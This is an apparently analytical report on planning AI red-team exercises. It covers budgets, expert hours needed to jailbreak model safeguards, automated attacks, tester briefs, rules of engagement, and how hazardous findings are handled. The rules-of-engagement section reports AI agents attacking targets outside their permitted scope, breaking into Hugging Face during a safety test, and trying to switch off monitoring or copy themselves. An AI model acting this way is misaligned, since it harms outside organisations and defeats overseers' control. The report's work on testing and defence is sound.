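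A token limit is also hard to interpret without knowing the scaffold. In 2025 UK AISI spent two weeks improving its scaffold for hacking tasks, and the improved version needed about 13% of the tokens to reach the same 25% success rate. Even with a higher token limit, a team with a poor scaffold may learn less than a team with a good one.

The best check on a token budget is to plot the score against tokens used and see whether the curve has flattened. If it is still rising at the limit, testers can run a few attempts with several times as many tokens. For some tests this costs little. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a median run of Zero Energy took about 15 hours and cost 168 dollars, so the model's 12 runs cost about 2,000 dollars. All 12 succeeded, but the 95% interval for the success rate is still 74% to 100%.

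GPT-6 Astra, the older model, solved every run it finished. Testers should report how many runs stopped early and whether those runs counted as failures, because otherwise a time or token limit can lower the score without anyone noticing.

Building a hard test can cost far more than running it. UK AISI expected its Zero Energy test to resist every model released in 2026, but The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients want a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, built on serious unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy these for 50,000 to 100,000 dollars each, in a market where Russia and North Korea also bid. An organiser who budgets only for tokens and salaries may be left with old tests that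 the model solves easily.

### Expert hours as a measure of safeguards

UK AISI also uses expert time to measure how strong safeguards are. Its 2025 report compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to build a working universal jailbreak for biological misuse against the first, and more than seven hours against the second, about 40 times as long. The finished attacks worked about equally well (98% and 89% of the time), so the models differed mainly in the effort needed to break them. The first attack exploited a publicly known weakness, while the second attack was new.

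The times differ just as much within a single generation of models. In the same category, one recent model took 30 minutes and another developer's took roughly ten times as long. One model took 5 hours for biology and 10 minutes for another category. An open-weight model took 20 minutes, while a well-defended closed one took 5 hours. A single figure for a model can therefore be very misleading, especially if it comes from biology, where developers have worked hardest on safeguards. UK AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. Better safeguards seem to come mainly from the effort a company puts into them.

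More recent figures don't show steady improvement. UK AISI needed six hours to get past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and often only hours for the stronger ones on GPT-5.6. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead estimates what an attacker would have to pay to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under 300 dollars each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

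GPT-5.6 Sol therefore held in FAR.AI's test in July, but UK AISI had broken into the same family of models within hours. Both results can be right, because the effort it takes to defeat a safeguard depends on who is attacking and under what conditions:

- Skill. UK AISI's attackers are specialists, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer.
- Prior knowledge. OpenAI's outside red teams return launch after launch and build up their methods, so the hours for one launch leave out years of practice.
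- Tools and information. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI could see the exact policy wording, the reasoning of the program that checks answers, and the classifiers' verdicts as they happened.
- Stopping rule. UK AISI stops when it has an attack that works across many requests and gets answers nearly as good as an unprotected model's. A team that stops at the first harmful answer will report a much shorter time. If a team finds nothing, its hours show only when the money ran out.

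The time an attack takes also depends on luck. If experts had the same chance of success in every hour and needed six hours on average, one attempt in 20 would succeed within about 18 minutes and one in 20 would take more than 18 hours. Single attacks on two equally strong models would then differ in length by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of cases, and by a factor of ten or more in about 18%. UK AISI's 40-fold gap therefore probably reflects a real difference in strength, particularly since the public weakness that defeated the first model wasn't enough against the second. A tenfold gap based on one attack per model is much weaker evidence of such a difference.

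The 3/*n* rule also works for hours. If experts spend 100 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the upper bound on their success rate is 3 per 100 hours, or about one every 33 hours. This bound is useful to report, but it applies only to experts with similar skill and information.

### What automation makes cheaper

Automated red teaming uses software, often another AI model, to write attacks, send them and grade the answers. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, to search for universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6. The best attack it found barely reduced the model's hacking ability. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of a benchmark's tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

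People still found more attacks. Four outside organisations tested the safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch, but UK AISI's specialists still got through. Comparing the specialists with the automated search is imperfect, because they had inside information and the search may have removed easier attacks first. But the result is good evidence that even very large amounts of computing power don't yet replace skilled attackers.

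Automated testing also requires a choice between many cheap attempts and a few good ones. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between a small, cheap attacking model and a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. This method was right 63% of the time, only slightly better than the 54% from always picking the model that won more often. When the choice mattered most, accuracy rose to 79%. In one case, the cheap model beat the better one by making ten times as many queries.

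In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) claim that their company's red-teaming agent cuts set-up from weeks to hours and leaves people to decide what to probe. The company sells security tools, so it has an interest in this claim, but the division of labour is plausible because software may never test scenarios involving water plants unless someone tells it to.

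People also have to check the results. Suppose software collects a million answers, 100 of which are harmful, and an automated grader catches all 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. An expert would then have to read about 10,100 flagged answers, which takes 337 hours at two minutes each. The team could read a random 500 of them in 17 hours and expect to find about five harmful ones. That is enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate, but about 95 harmful answers would go unread. Queries are now cheap enough that reading the answers may be the largest item in the budget.

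## Briefing red teamers on priority risks

Extra queries would not have helped the security firm in the opening example, because its brief never pointed it towards water plants. A team with a limited budget can't try everything, so whoever writes the brief strongly influences what the team finds.

### What a brief contains and who sets the priorities

Ahmad and colleagues consider instructions a critical part of the red-teaming method and list what the instructions might include. Each item helps testers but can also narrow their search.

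| Item | How it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model or product, with known abilities and limits | Testers don't waste time on tasks that are beyond the model | The limits may come from an older checkpoint |
| Existing safeguards | Testers can look for gaps between them | Testers may neglect dangers that no safeguard covers |
| Guidance on the interface | Testers start work sooner | Testers may use only the features it explains |
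| Priority risks and threat models (who might cause which harm, and how) | Specialists work on the dangers they know | Other risks get little attention |
| Reporting format | The developer can compare findings and turn them into automated tests | Testers may not report a finding that fits no category |

OpenAI usually asks testers to report the prompt and the answer, the type of risk, a rating on a fixed scale, and how they chose the rating.

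The developer's staff generally choose the first priorities, because they see early test results and know which abilities they expect to improve. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list. OpenAI prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, but was more concerned with misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest starting each area with questions or hypotheses about who might harm whom, and how. They write that these hypotheses "can anchor the findings", which they consider a benefit because testers then know why they are testing something. But the hypotheses may also anchor testers in the psychological sense, leading them to rely too heavily on the first ideas they are given.

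### Anchoring and missed findings

Anchoring is the tendency of a starting value to pull later estimates towards it. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty* described people who watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated an unrelated quantity, the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 45% among those who saw 65 and 25% among those who saw 10, according to Read the Sequences' *Anchoring and Adjustment*.

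Two errors in radiology are closer to those a red team might make. In satisfaction of search, a radiologist finds one problem, stops looking and misses another. In inattentional blindness, someone concentrating on one task fails to notice something unexpected in plain view. In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013) tested inattentional blindness by asking 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in chest scans. The last set of scans included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of them had looked straight at it.

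Radiologists looking for one thing can miss another that matters to patients. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment in which 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in a series of scans. The last scan also showed a large breast mass, and 33 of them didn't report it. Years of experience made no difference to whether they did.

The same review contains good evidence for telling people what to look for. In a study of 60 patients with known brain lesions, radiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. But in another experiment, radiologists who thought they were examining a liver or kidney donor searched that organ more thoroughly but found no more abnormalities there than in the other organ.

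It is hard to know how far these findings apply to red teaming. A radiologist can see the whole scan, while a red teamer sees only the answers to questions that somebody thought to ask, so a narrow brief could do more damage in red teaming. On the other hand, red teamers have days instead of seconds, and can follow up a strange answer. These experiments are a good reason to test how briefs affect red teamers, but we can't use them to estimate the size of the effect.

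### Tests of red-team instructions

Few researchers have tested this directly. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to a single risk area with its own list of subcategories. They then ran the most direct test so far, though with AI attackers instead of people.

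The experiment started with five real sets of instructions written for human red teamers. A model rewrote each set for three types of harm, at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broad version named only "physical harm", the medium version named loss of life, and the specific version added instructions for making a particular poison. An AI attacker used each of the 45 versions to write 100 attacks on each of five open-weight models, and another model judged the answers. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

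| Type of harm | Broad | Medium | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More detailed instructions lowered the success rate for autonomy and physical harm, but the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm. Requests that named a severe harm may have made well-guarded models refuse. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%, against 14.4% without) and less often when they defined the harm (15.1%, against 18.7% without). These two comparisons are weaker evidence because they depend on which of the five original texts happened to contain examples or definitions. The main patterns held when a frontier model wrote the attacks.

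Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms its instructions never mentioned. That is surely right, but their experiment didn't test it. They measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different flaws the attackers found or whether a brief about one danger made them miss another. The attackers were also simulated, and people may respond to instructions differently. Feffer and colleagues say their simulations are no substitute for research with human participants.

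Leaving out the priorities doesn't guarantee a broad search either, because the testers' own preconceptions then shape it. *STAR* (2024), a paper on organising human red teams, warns that people with open-ended instructions may drift towards flaws that are familiar or easy to exploit, especially if the organiser rewards harms that are easy to identify.

### The case for a detailed brief

A detailed brief is most valuable when time is short. If a team has two and a half days to run its tests and spends one of them working out which risks matter, it has only a day and a half left for testing. Specialist risks need detail too, because a virologist who doesn't know which laboratory steps worry the developer may spend hours on textbook material. Sharing internal results is itself a form of access, and it also saves testers from reporting flaws that the developer is already fixing.

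Detailed briefs also make results easier to compare. If two teams try the same requests and use the same grading criteria, a difference in their results probably comes from the model or the attackers. If each team chooses its own requests, the difference could just as easily come from the requests.

OpenAI reports that the outside cyber campaigns in its GPT-5.5 safeguard tests used priority misuse prompts and grading criteria. In biology, OpenAI supplied some of the prompts and criteria, and experts developed other criteria that fit OpenAI's list of biological risks. OpenAI's fixed list of cyber queries made it possible to report that UK AISI's jailbreak worked on all of them. Testers in the campaigns could also check whether later safeguard settings stopped earlier attacks.

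OpenAI largely decided what counted as dangerous, which limits what the campaigns could show. Its claim to have blocked every verified "high-severity" jailbreak from the campaigns depends on the criteria testers used. If OpenAI had overlooked a dangerous kind of request, the campaigns could have gone well without anyone trying it. The experts' own criteria in biology reduce this problem, but testers might still miss a danger that isn't on OpenAI's list.

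### Estimating what two teams missed

Organisers can estimate how many flaws remain by comparing what two teams found. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with five on both lists. The first team found a third of the second team's flaws. If it also found about a third of all the flaws, the model has about 60 (20 × 15 / 5), and the two teams together have found 30, or half.

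If both teams work from the same detailed brief, they will probably find more flaws in common. Suppose 12 flaws now appear on both lists.

| | Independent searches | Shared brief |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found by each team | 20 and 15 | 20 and 15 |
| Found by both | 5 | 12 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 25 |
| Different flaws found | 30 | 23 |
| Apparent coverage | 50% | 92% |

The teams with the shared brief found seven fewer flaws, yet they seem to have found nearly everything. Both estimates could describe the same model. Suppose it has 60 flaws, 25 of them in areas the brief covers. Two teams that search only those areas and find 20 and 15 flaws would have 12 in common on average (20 × 15 / 25). The estimate of 25 is then correct for those areas, but the teams have found only 23 of the model's 60 flaws (38%).

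The method is also imprecise with numbers this small. If the independent teams had both found six of the same flaws instead of five, the estimate would fall to 50, and with four it would rise to 75. Some flaws are easier to find than others, so even independent teams tend to find the same ones, which makes the estimate too low. It is safest to treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

The comparison only works if both teams count flaws the same way. If one team records a universal jailbreak as a single flaw and the other records it once for every request it unlocks, the overlap is meaningless. So it makes sense to give all teams the same reporting format, even if they get different priorities.

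### Briefs that leave room for surprises

An organiser can keep most of the benefits of a detailed brief by changing when testers get it and who gets it. One option is to let testers explore freely before giving them the priorities. They still need to know how to use the interface and what they mustn't touch, but they record their own findings and suspicions before the developer's list can influence them. Ahmad and colleagues report that open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 uncovered gaps in how the model handled misinformation, sexual content and self-harm, and that OpenAI then built automated tests for some of them. In a five-day testing period, one day of free exploration seems reasonable.

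Another option is to give different teams different briefs. Hults and colleagues suggest something similar for medicine, where a second reviewer with a different goal might notice what the first overlooked. *STAR* discusses instructions with parameters that the organiser can vary, so one tester might be assigned a novice criminal targeting phones, and another a disgruntled engineer targeting water plants. One team could also challenge the brief itself. Majumdar and colleagues describe an Israeli intelligence unit, Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite side"), set up after the 1973 Yom Kippur War to challenge prevailing assumptions.

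Giving the teams different briefs can make the two-team estimate too high. Teams that search separate areas may find none of the same flaws, and the formula then gives an infinite total. Organisers can avoid this by comparing only the flaws found in areas that both teams searched, for example during a period of free exploration.

Organisers can also check how good the testers are at finding flaws. Before testing starts, the developer gives a third party a sealed list of the flaws it already knows about. Afterwards, everyone can see how many the testers rediscovered. The list also stops the developer from later claiming that it knew about an embarrassing finding all along. OpenAI uses a similar idea to test its models' research skills. Six tasks measure whether a model can rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments from real experiments without knowing what to look for.

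The drawbacks are that testers spend time on old problems and that the list contains only flaws the developer could find. Testers may be much worse at finding other flaws. The developer should also disclose any flaw that could endanger the testers or outsiders.

Planted flaws give the organiser more control. The developer adds flaws to an isolated copy of the system, as researchers do with hidden behaviours in auditing games, and counts how many the testers find. If they find 6 of 10, their detection rate is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88%. If they also found 18 real flaws, and real flaws were as easy to find as planted ones, the system would have about 30 real flaws, but could plausibly have between 21 and 69.

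Planting flaws can also show what testers miss because of a brief. Suppose the developer plants ten flaws in areas that the brief covers and ten elsewhere, and the testers find eight of the first group and two of the second. If the brief made no difference, a gap that large would occur only about 2% of the time. With five flaws in each group, finding four and one would be much weaker evidence, because chance would produce such a gap about 21% of the time. A second team with the opposite priorities would help show whether the flaws outside the brief were just harder to find. Few organisers would do this for every launch, but one careful experiment with human red teamers would provide much of the evidence missing from Feffer and colleagues' work.

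The easiest precaution is to reserve some hours for risks that nobody has listed. Developers rarely commit to doing this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 companies and gave none of them more than 10% for committing to a process for finding unknown types of risk. Nine of the companies monitored only two to four risk areas. The assessment covered written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice. But an organiser who copies priorities from such a policy will also miss the risks it omits.

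Reserving a fifth of the expert hours for risks not on the list is a sensible starting point, though no study supports a particular figure. The organiser should protect these hours if the schedule slips, because a team that is behind will be tempted to finish the listed risks first. The reporting form also needs a space for findings that fit no category.

The right mix depends on how well anyone understands the model. For a minor update, a detailed brief and half a day spent looking for unlisted risks are probably enough. After a large jump in ability, the developer's list is more likely to be out of date, so free exploration and teams with different briefs are worth the extra time. The final report should include the brief. If publishing it would help attackers, the report can describe which risks the brief named, how specific it was, and whether it gave examples or definitions, as Feffer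 and colleagues recommend.

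## Rules of engagement and hazardous outputs

A brief sets out where testers should look, and the rules of engagement are the written terms on what they may access, keep, report and publish. These rules once had to control only people, but an AI agent under test can also break them, as some did in 2026.

### Permitted targets and isolation

An organiser should list the systems that testers and agents may touch and put everything else off limits, because a list of forbidden systems would never be complete for an agent with internet access. The network has to block all other connections, since the list alone won't reliably restrain a model. When UK AISI told GPT-6 Astra that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still sometimes attacked simulated targets elsewhere.

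Isolation failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. Hundreds of agents worked together on the attack, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack. It has also been reviewing its agents' activities and notifying organisations they affected, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts the attack among 80 incidents that he says showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports.

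UK AISI's failure began with its own scoping decision to give agents open internet access for its hacking exercise. It has since tightened that access and added live monitoring.

The Hugging Face attack is a reason to test the isolation before testing the model. A person can test the isolation in minutes by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox. UK AISI's case is a reason to ask first whether the task needs internet access. If a contractor builds the test environment, the rules should name one person to confirm that the isolation works, because otherwise the developer and the contractor may each assume the other has checked.

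### Stop conditions and notification

Live monitoring is much more useful if the rules specify what ends a test. Suppose UK AISI had done the exercise's 122 runs one at a time and stopped the exercise at the first action against a real person or organisation. If the ten runs with such actions came in random order among the 122, the first would have been about the 11th run on average (123/11), and the other nine would not have happened.

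Agents running in parallel leave less time to react. If 50 agents each act every 30 seconds and a person takes an hour to read an alert, the agents take 6,000 more actions in the meantime. Software should therefore pause every run automatically and leave a person to decide whether to restart. Sensible reasons to pause include:

- an agent contacts an address or account that isn't on the permitted list;
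- an agent tries to switch off its monitoring or copy itself elsewhere;
- someone appears to be using a tester's login from an unexpected place;
- a tester gets dangerous weapons information in more detail than the test needs.

The rules should also name the people to notify and set a deadline for each kind of finding. If an agent attacks a real system, testers should tell the system's owner and the developer within an hour, because the owner may be the only one who can contain the damage. A day seems reasonable for a universal jailbreak. Less urgent findings can wait for the report.

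Confidentiality terms can hinder testers from warning the victims of an attack. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treat all outputs of an unreleased model as confidential. Read literally, they would require a tester who saw such a model attack someone's server to get OpenAI's written permission before telling the owner. They allow disclosures that the law or a court requires, but a voluntary warning may not qualify. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so the full contracts may deal with this. An organiser should check the contract and, if necessary, add an exception for urgent warnings to victims. These warnings needn't mention the model.

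### Who keeps the logs

Outside testers usually want zero data retention, meaning the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. A developer that kept their questions could train the model on them, and stored attacks would reveal methods the testers may also use on other companies' models. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice need the testers' express permission to store or analyse this material.

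Several developers told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that they already worked this way. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai said they did not log or retain outside testers' inputs and outputs. Anthropic has described using zero-retention settings. OpenAI offered zero retention on request, if technically feasible before release, so it could still refuse in the period when testers most often need it.

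But developers have good reasons to want logs. Someone who stole a login for a helpful-only model could ask it for anything, and without logs the developer wouldn't know what the thief had learned. Logs also help in investigating accidents. OpenAI's researchers used the agents' written reasoning to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to help analyse the records. If an outside evaluator's agents had carried out the attack under zero retention, the evaluator's own files might have been the only record of it.

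Zero retention also rules out some tests. Developers detect abuse partly by searching past conversations, so a team testing this monitoring has to let the developer keep and read its traffic.

The Code allows this if evaluators give permission. An organiser could agree a retention rule for each kind of test instead of one for the whole engagement.

| Test | What the developer keeps | What the testers keep |
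|---|---|---|
| Private questions that measure ability | Only the number and times of queries | Everything |
| Attacks on safeguards | Nothing at first, then the attacks that worked | Everything until the fix is confirmed |
| Monitoring and account bans | Everything, for a fixed period and never for training | Their own copy |
| Agents with tools | Automatic alerts, plus an encrypted record for use after an incident | Everything, including network traffic |

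A developer can learn little about testers' methods from the number and timing of their queries, but a sudden burst at night could still reveal a stolen login. For tests of agents, a third party could hold the key to the encrypted record so that the developer can't read the testers' methods without cause. Google's 2025 arrangement was close to the one suggested here for attacks on safeguards. Google kept no logs, but evaluators shared prompts and answers where both sides had agreed.

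### Confidentiality and publication

OpenAI's excerpts let testers use their work for research and academic publication if the use isn't commercial, reveals no confidential information, and has OpenAI's written approval. The agreement's terms are also confidential. Under another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets.

The definition of an unreleased model includes "versions and snapshots" that the public doesn't have when the tester wants to publish. This could matter a lot for tests with safeguards off, because helpful-only variants and early checkpoints normally never reach the public. Once OpenAI releases a model, results from the released version are easier to publish, but on a literal reading, the results that best show what the model can do stay confidential unless OpenAI approves them.

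OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR wrote about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and says it didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it considered the review reasonable and the evaluation a step forward.

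Other developers' terms vary widely. The 2025 entries below come from the Future of Life Institute, and the October 2026 entries come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Developer | What outside testers may publish |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Pre-release work only with approval; tests they run independently on the released model without it |
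| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No right to publish reported; Google's experts rate the findings and write internal reports |
| xAI, 2025 | Findings after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, 2025 | Findings without approval, once the model is out |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Findings after company review and possible redaction |
| Anthropic, October 2026, narrow investigations | Findings only with approval |
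| Anthropic, October 2026, deeper access | Findings without approval; Anthropic may redact, and testers may publicly challenge the redactions |

Z.ai's terms, as the company describes them, are the most generous. Under Anthropic's newer terms, SecureBio started with the narrow kind of access and METR got the deepest. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

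A tester's right to report redactions is valuable even if it can't prevent them, because a developer that can't remove findings silently has to consider how a removal will look. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still couldn't check the missing evidence, and METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what was removed.

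OpenAI accepted similar rights for its embedded assessors in November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full, unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. This is a useful safeguard because the committee can act on findings that the public never sees, although it is still part of the organisation under assessment.

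### Payment and conflicts of interest

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results. Google DeepMind also pays evaluators for their time. Transluce took no payment for its OpenAI pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

Even when payment doesn't depend on the result, outside evaluators can feel pressure because the developer chooses whom to invite next time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

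Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate. Personal ties are harder to avoid in a small field. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some of its people have close personal relationships with AI company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers.

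Since complete separation is unrealistic, disclosure matters more. Organisations that adopt the AEF-1 standard answer questions about their testing conditions and conflicts of interest. In its answers for GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio disclosed that it got four of the five business days of testing that OpenAI had agreed to. Without that disclosure, readers would probably have assumed that SecureBio got the agreed time.

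### Legal protection for testers

Red teamers do things that would normally get them banned or sued. An agreement can protect them by authorising attacks on named systems and promising that the developer won't sue or close accounts over good-faith work within the rules. This promise is called a safe harbour. OpenAI's contract excerpts don't include one, but they cover only publication and confidentiality, so it may be elsewhere in the contracts. People who test without an agreement have the least protection, since the developer may lock them out of their accounts before they finish.

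A developer can offer testers safe harbour for attacks on its own systems, but it can't authorise a tester's agent to break into somebody else's server. The agreement should therefore specify who pays for damage to outsiders and who defends the testers if a victim sues. If the developer built the test environment and its isolation failed, the developer seems the right party to pay.

### The OpenAI dismissals

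The developer's employees may need protection as well. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The two sides give very different accounts of the dismissals.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had acknowledged in an open letter. It told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the misconduct wasn't limited to work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising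 concerns.

The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, but says he first removed company secrets and got permission to discuss it. Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, and that she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access.

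The dismissals followed an investigation into a press leak about Astra's design. According to Balesni, investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Signal messages between them. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press. METR has since hired him and declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

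Outsiders can't settle this dispute because OpenAI hasn't published which information it believes the researchers mishandled. But the risk to testing is the same whichever account is right. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and frightened employees are less likely to tell evaluators which records to ask for. OpenAI says it agrees with the researchers' recommendations, which include continued cooperation with outside evaluators.

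Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for contact between staff and auditors, which could specify the approved channels, what staff may discuss, and whether disappearing messages are allowed. Anthropic tells its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architecture. OpenAI's list of pre-approved employees is harder to work with, because Apollo's assessors must involve the company before talking in depth with anyone not on it. METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

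### Why some findings are dangerous to record

Some findings would be dangerous even if every contract worked as intended. A red team that shows a model can help with a weapon may have recorded that help in its findings.

| Finding | Why a record is dangerous | What reduces the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical help | It may supply practical judgement that a beginner lacks | Very little, because nobody can withdraw the knowledge |
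| A working attack on software | Someone with little skill may be able to run it | A software update, once people install it |
| A universal jailbreak | It opens up nearly every prohibited request in a field | A fix by the developer, though other companies' models may have the same weakness |

An expert's comments on a model's answer can be more dangerous than the answer itself. If a model describes a laboratory procedure with a serious mistake, the answer may be useless to a novice until a reviewer writes down the mistake and its correction. Lists of test questions also need care, since they may show which steps specialists consider hardest.

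Hazardous findings need their own confidentiality rules, with no automatic expiry. OpenAI's two-year limit on confidentiality makes sense for business plans, but a model's dangerous answer to a biology question may be just as dangerous in the third year, and it isn't obviously a trade secret.

### Handling hazardous findings

Hurel and colleagues recommend established security principles for outside testing, such as sharing information only with people who need it, keeping as little data as possible, and ending access on time. The following steps apply these principles to hazardous outputs.

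1. Before testing starts, decide how much detail the test needs. If an expert can judge the model's ability from an outline, testers should stop there and not ask for the full instructions.

2. Choose a few vetted readers for each field. A biologist has no reason to read a working software attack, and the project manager probably doesn't need to read either.

3. Keep very few copies, in encrypted storage, and none in email or chat. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year, three copies would carry a 3% risk and 40 copies a 33% risk.

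4. Circulate summaries instead of transcripts. A summary can give the type of task, the hours of work, the number of successes and the expert's rating without the method. UK AISI's six hours for GPT-5.5's jailbreak told readers a lot about the safeguards without helping anyone to repeat the attack.

5. Ask a second specialist to check the summary before it goes out. Details that seem harmless separately may reveal the method together. Each redaction should carry a label that says whether it protects the public or the company's business, because readers have more reason to accept the first than the second.

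6. Tell whoever can fix the problem. A jailbreak goes to the model's developer, who should also consider warning competitors if their models may share the weakness. A software flaw goes to the people who maintain the software, with an agreed date for publication so that they can't ignore it indefinitely.

7. Set a destruction date, and name the person who will confirm the deletion. The tester can keep a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. If a dispute arises and the developer still has a copy, the hash shows whether anyone has altered it.

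If old attacks are destroyed early, the developer can't use them to re-test the release candidate and later models. One encrypted copy with the developer is usually enough for re-testing, and the testers can delete theirs once they have confirmed the fix. For biological findings, the developer may be able to re-test with only the question and a scoring guide, so it can delete the dangerous answer much sooner.

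## Red teaming after launch and after model updates

Developers save old attacks because a model keeps changing after launch. A pre-launch test covers the weights, safeguards and tools in place at the time, and any of these may be different a month later.

### Why pre-launch results go out of date

Safeguards can change within days. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 11 June it had changed how the product blocks requests for help with building frontier AI and revised the system card to match. Developers also tend to launch with strict safeguards and loosen them later. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. Each time a developer loosens its safeguards, the pre-launch test results overstate their strength.

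New tools can make a model more capable without any change to its weights. For example, OpenAI introduced an "ultra" mode with GPT-5.6 in which the model passes parts of a task to subagents. Outsiders also keep improving their scaffolds. For this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and EU rules, treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

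Launch also exposes a model to far more people. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), internal and outside teams attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. If the total was 3,000 hours, then by the 3/*n* rule, equally skilled attackers could still succeed as often as once per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 200 such attackers each spending ten hours a week on the released model would find two universal jailbreaks, on average, in the first week. The true rate may be much lower, but the pre-launch test can't show that.

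### What continuing work can find

Developers and outsiders test released models in four main ways.

| Form of work | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Standing programmes with government institutes | Flaws that take inside information or several steps to exploit | Risks outside the institute's field |
| Bug bounties | New universal jailbreaks for a fixed set of questions | Dangers that the questions don't cover |
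| Scheduled automated attacks | The return of old weaknesses, soon after a change | New ideas |
| Outside research on the public product | Problems that nobody put on a list | Causes, since researchers can't see the safeguards' workings |

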